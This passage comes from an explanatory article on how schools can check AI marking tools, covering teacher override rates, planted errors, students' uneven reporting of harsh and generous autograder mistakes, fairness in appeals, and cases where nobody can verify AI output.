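| AI marks that are wrong | Wrong marks fixed | Correct marks spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
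| 30 | 0 | 30 | 60 |

A higher override rate wouldn't prove that staff are careful either, since they may be changing correct marks.

A sudden shift in how often teachers change the tool's marks is still worth investigating. If they changed 6% of marks last term and 1% this term, the tool may have improved or the teachers may have stopped reading. Planting a few errors would help show which.

### Pupils and parents as a further check

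Students know things about their work that teachers don't, and they have a strong interest in the mark it gets. Teachers told Tian and colleagues that students examined AI evaluations for fairness. One teacher asked students whether they would mind if AI graded everything, and they all said they would, because they wanted to know that the teacher was reading their work.

But people are much better at noticing errors that hurt them. In *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, Li, Hsu and colleagues studied software that marked university students' short explanations of computer code. To make sure students met some mistakes, the researchers set the software to mark every answer to certain questions right and every answer to certain others wrong. The students were adults, so schoolchildren may behave differently.

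In interviews, students recognised 29 of 37 cases where the software had marked a right answer wrong, but only 16 of 50 where it had marked a wrong answer right. In an online survey with a button for reporting mistakes, participants reported 10 of 19 right answers marked wrong and 2 of 52 wrong answers marked right. Nearly half of them later said they had noticed mistakes they didn't report, so complaints don't capture every error that people notice.

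The software always showed model answers, so students could compare their work with them. But survey participants typically spent about seven seconds on this feedback when the software had marked a wrong answer right, compared with 14 when it had marked a right answer wrong. After allowing for time spent reading, Li and colleagues still found that students were less willing to admit a mistake once the software had accepted it.

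Suppose a school's marking tool makes 100 harsh errors and 100 generous ones. At the rates in the survey, pupils would report 53 of the harsh errors and four of the generous ones. A head of department might conclude that the tool was too strict and ask the supplier to make it more lenient, which would create more of the generous errors that pupils rarely report.

Generous errors harm pupils. In the survey, Li and colleagues estimated that students had a 16% chance of answering a similar question correctly after the software accepted a wrong answer, compared with 37% if it had marked that answer wrong. A school could ask pupils to compare their work with the mark scheme before they see the mark, and promise that nobody will lose marks on classwork for reporting a generous error.

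### Who knows enough to appeal

A pupil can't question a mark without some idea of what a good answer looks like. One student in the autograder study understood too little of the code to tell whether the software was right, so they agreed with it by default. But students with higher grades were slightly less likely to recognise a wrong answer that the software had accepted, possibly because they were more confident.

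Parents also may not know that AI suggested the mark, which criteria the teacher used or whom to ask. A parent who reads English well and has time to email the school is probably more likely to challenge a mark than one who works nights and needs an interpreter. If the school corrects only the errors that parents raise, pupils with confident parents will get more accurate marks, or at least higher ones.

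Public exams show that the number of appeals is a poor measure of accuracy, even when people do the marking. Schools Week's *Inside the exams factory* reports that in one year families and schools appealed 2,655 of 6.8 million grades, and exam boards changed 705. But it also cites Ofqual research in which candidates taking English received the "definitive" grade, the one senior examiners would give, only about half the time.

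Formal appeals are only some of the challenges made to grades. EdCentral, summarising an article by the exams critic Dennis Sherwood, reports about 330,000 grade challenges in 2024 and almost 75,000 changed grades. The total number of challenges probably includes requests for a review of marking, which normally come before an appeal. Nearly a quarter of the challenges succeeded, but this isn't the error rate for all grades because people choose which grades to challenge. Neither set of figures shows which families challenged grades.

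Schools in England should let pupils request a review of teacher-marked internal assessments, according to Ofqual's guide *Marking and moderation*. Ordinary classwork has no equivalent national procedure, and the legal rights to contest automated decisions may not apply once a teacher has been meaningfully involved. A school can make appeals fairer by telling every family, in a language they can read, when AI suggested a mark and how to question it. It can also ask parents questions they can answer, such as "Our records show that Daniel missed two days. Is that right?"

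### When nobody can check

A school should not use AI for a decision about a child if nobody can tell when the output is wrong. One example is a Somali translation of a letter withdrawing a pupil's support, if neither the school nor the family has anyone who can compare it with the English. Another is a program's forecast that determines whether a boy may take a course, if his teachers have no information beyond what the program used and can't find out how it produced the forecast.

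In these cases the school can pay for an interpreter, or let teachers decide from test results they can explain to the boy and his parents. Teachers' own forecasts are often wrong, but the parents can at least argue with a teacher's reasons.

Hunter and colleagues suggest removing AI from a workplace entirely as an extreme option, for instance if it regularly makes dangerous mistakes that staff don't catch. A school rarely needs to go that far. It could stop using a program's forecasts to choose courses but still let staff use them as a reason to talk with a pupil. It can also keep using monitoring software when nobody can count the cases it misses, as long as staff don't assume that a pupil is safe because there was no alert. Each alert still gives the safeguarding lead something to investigate.
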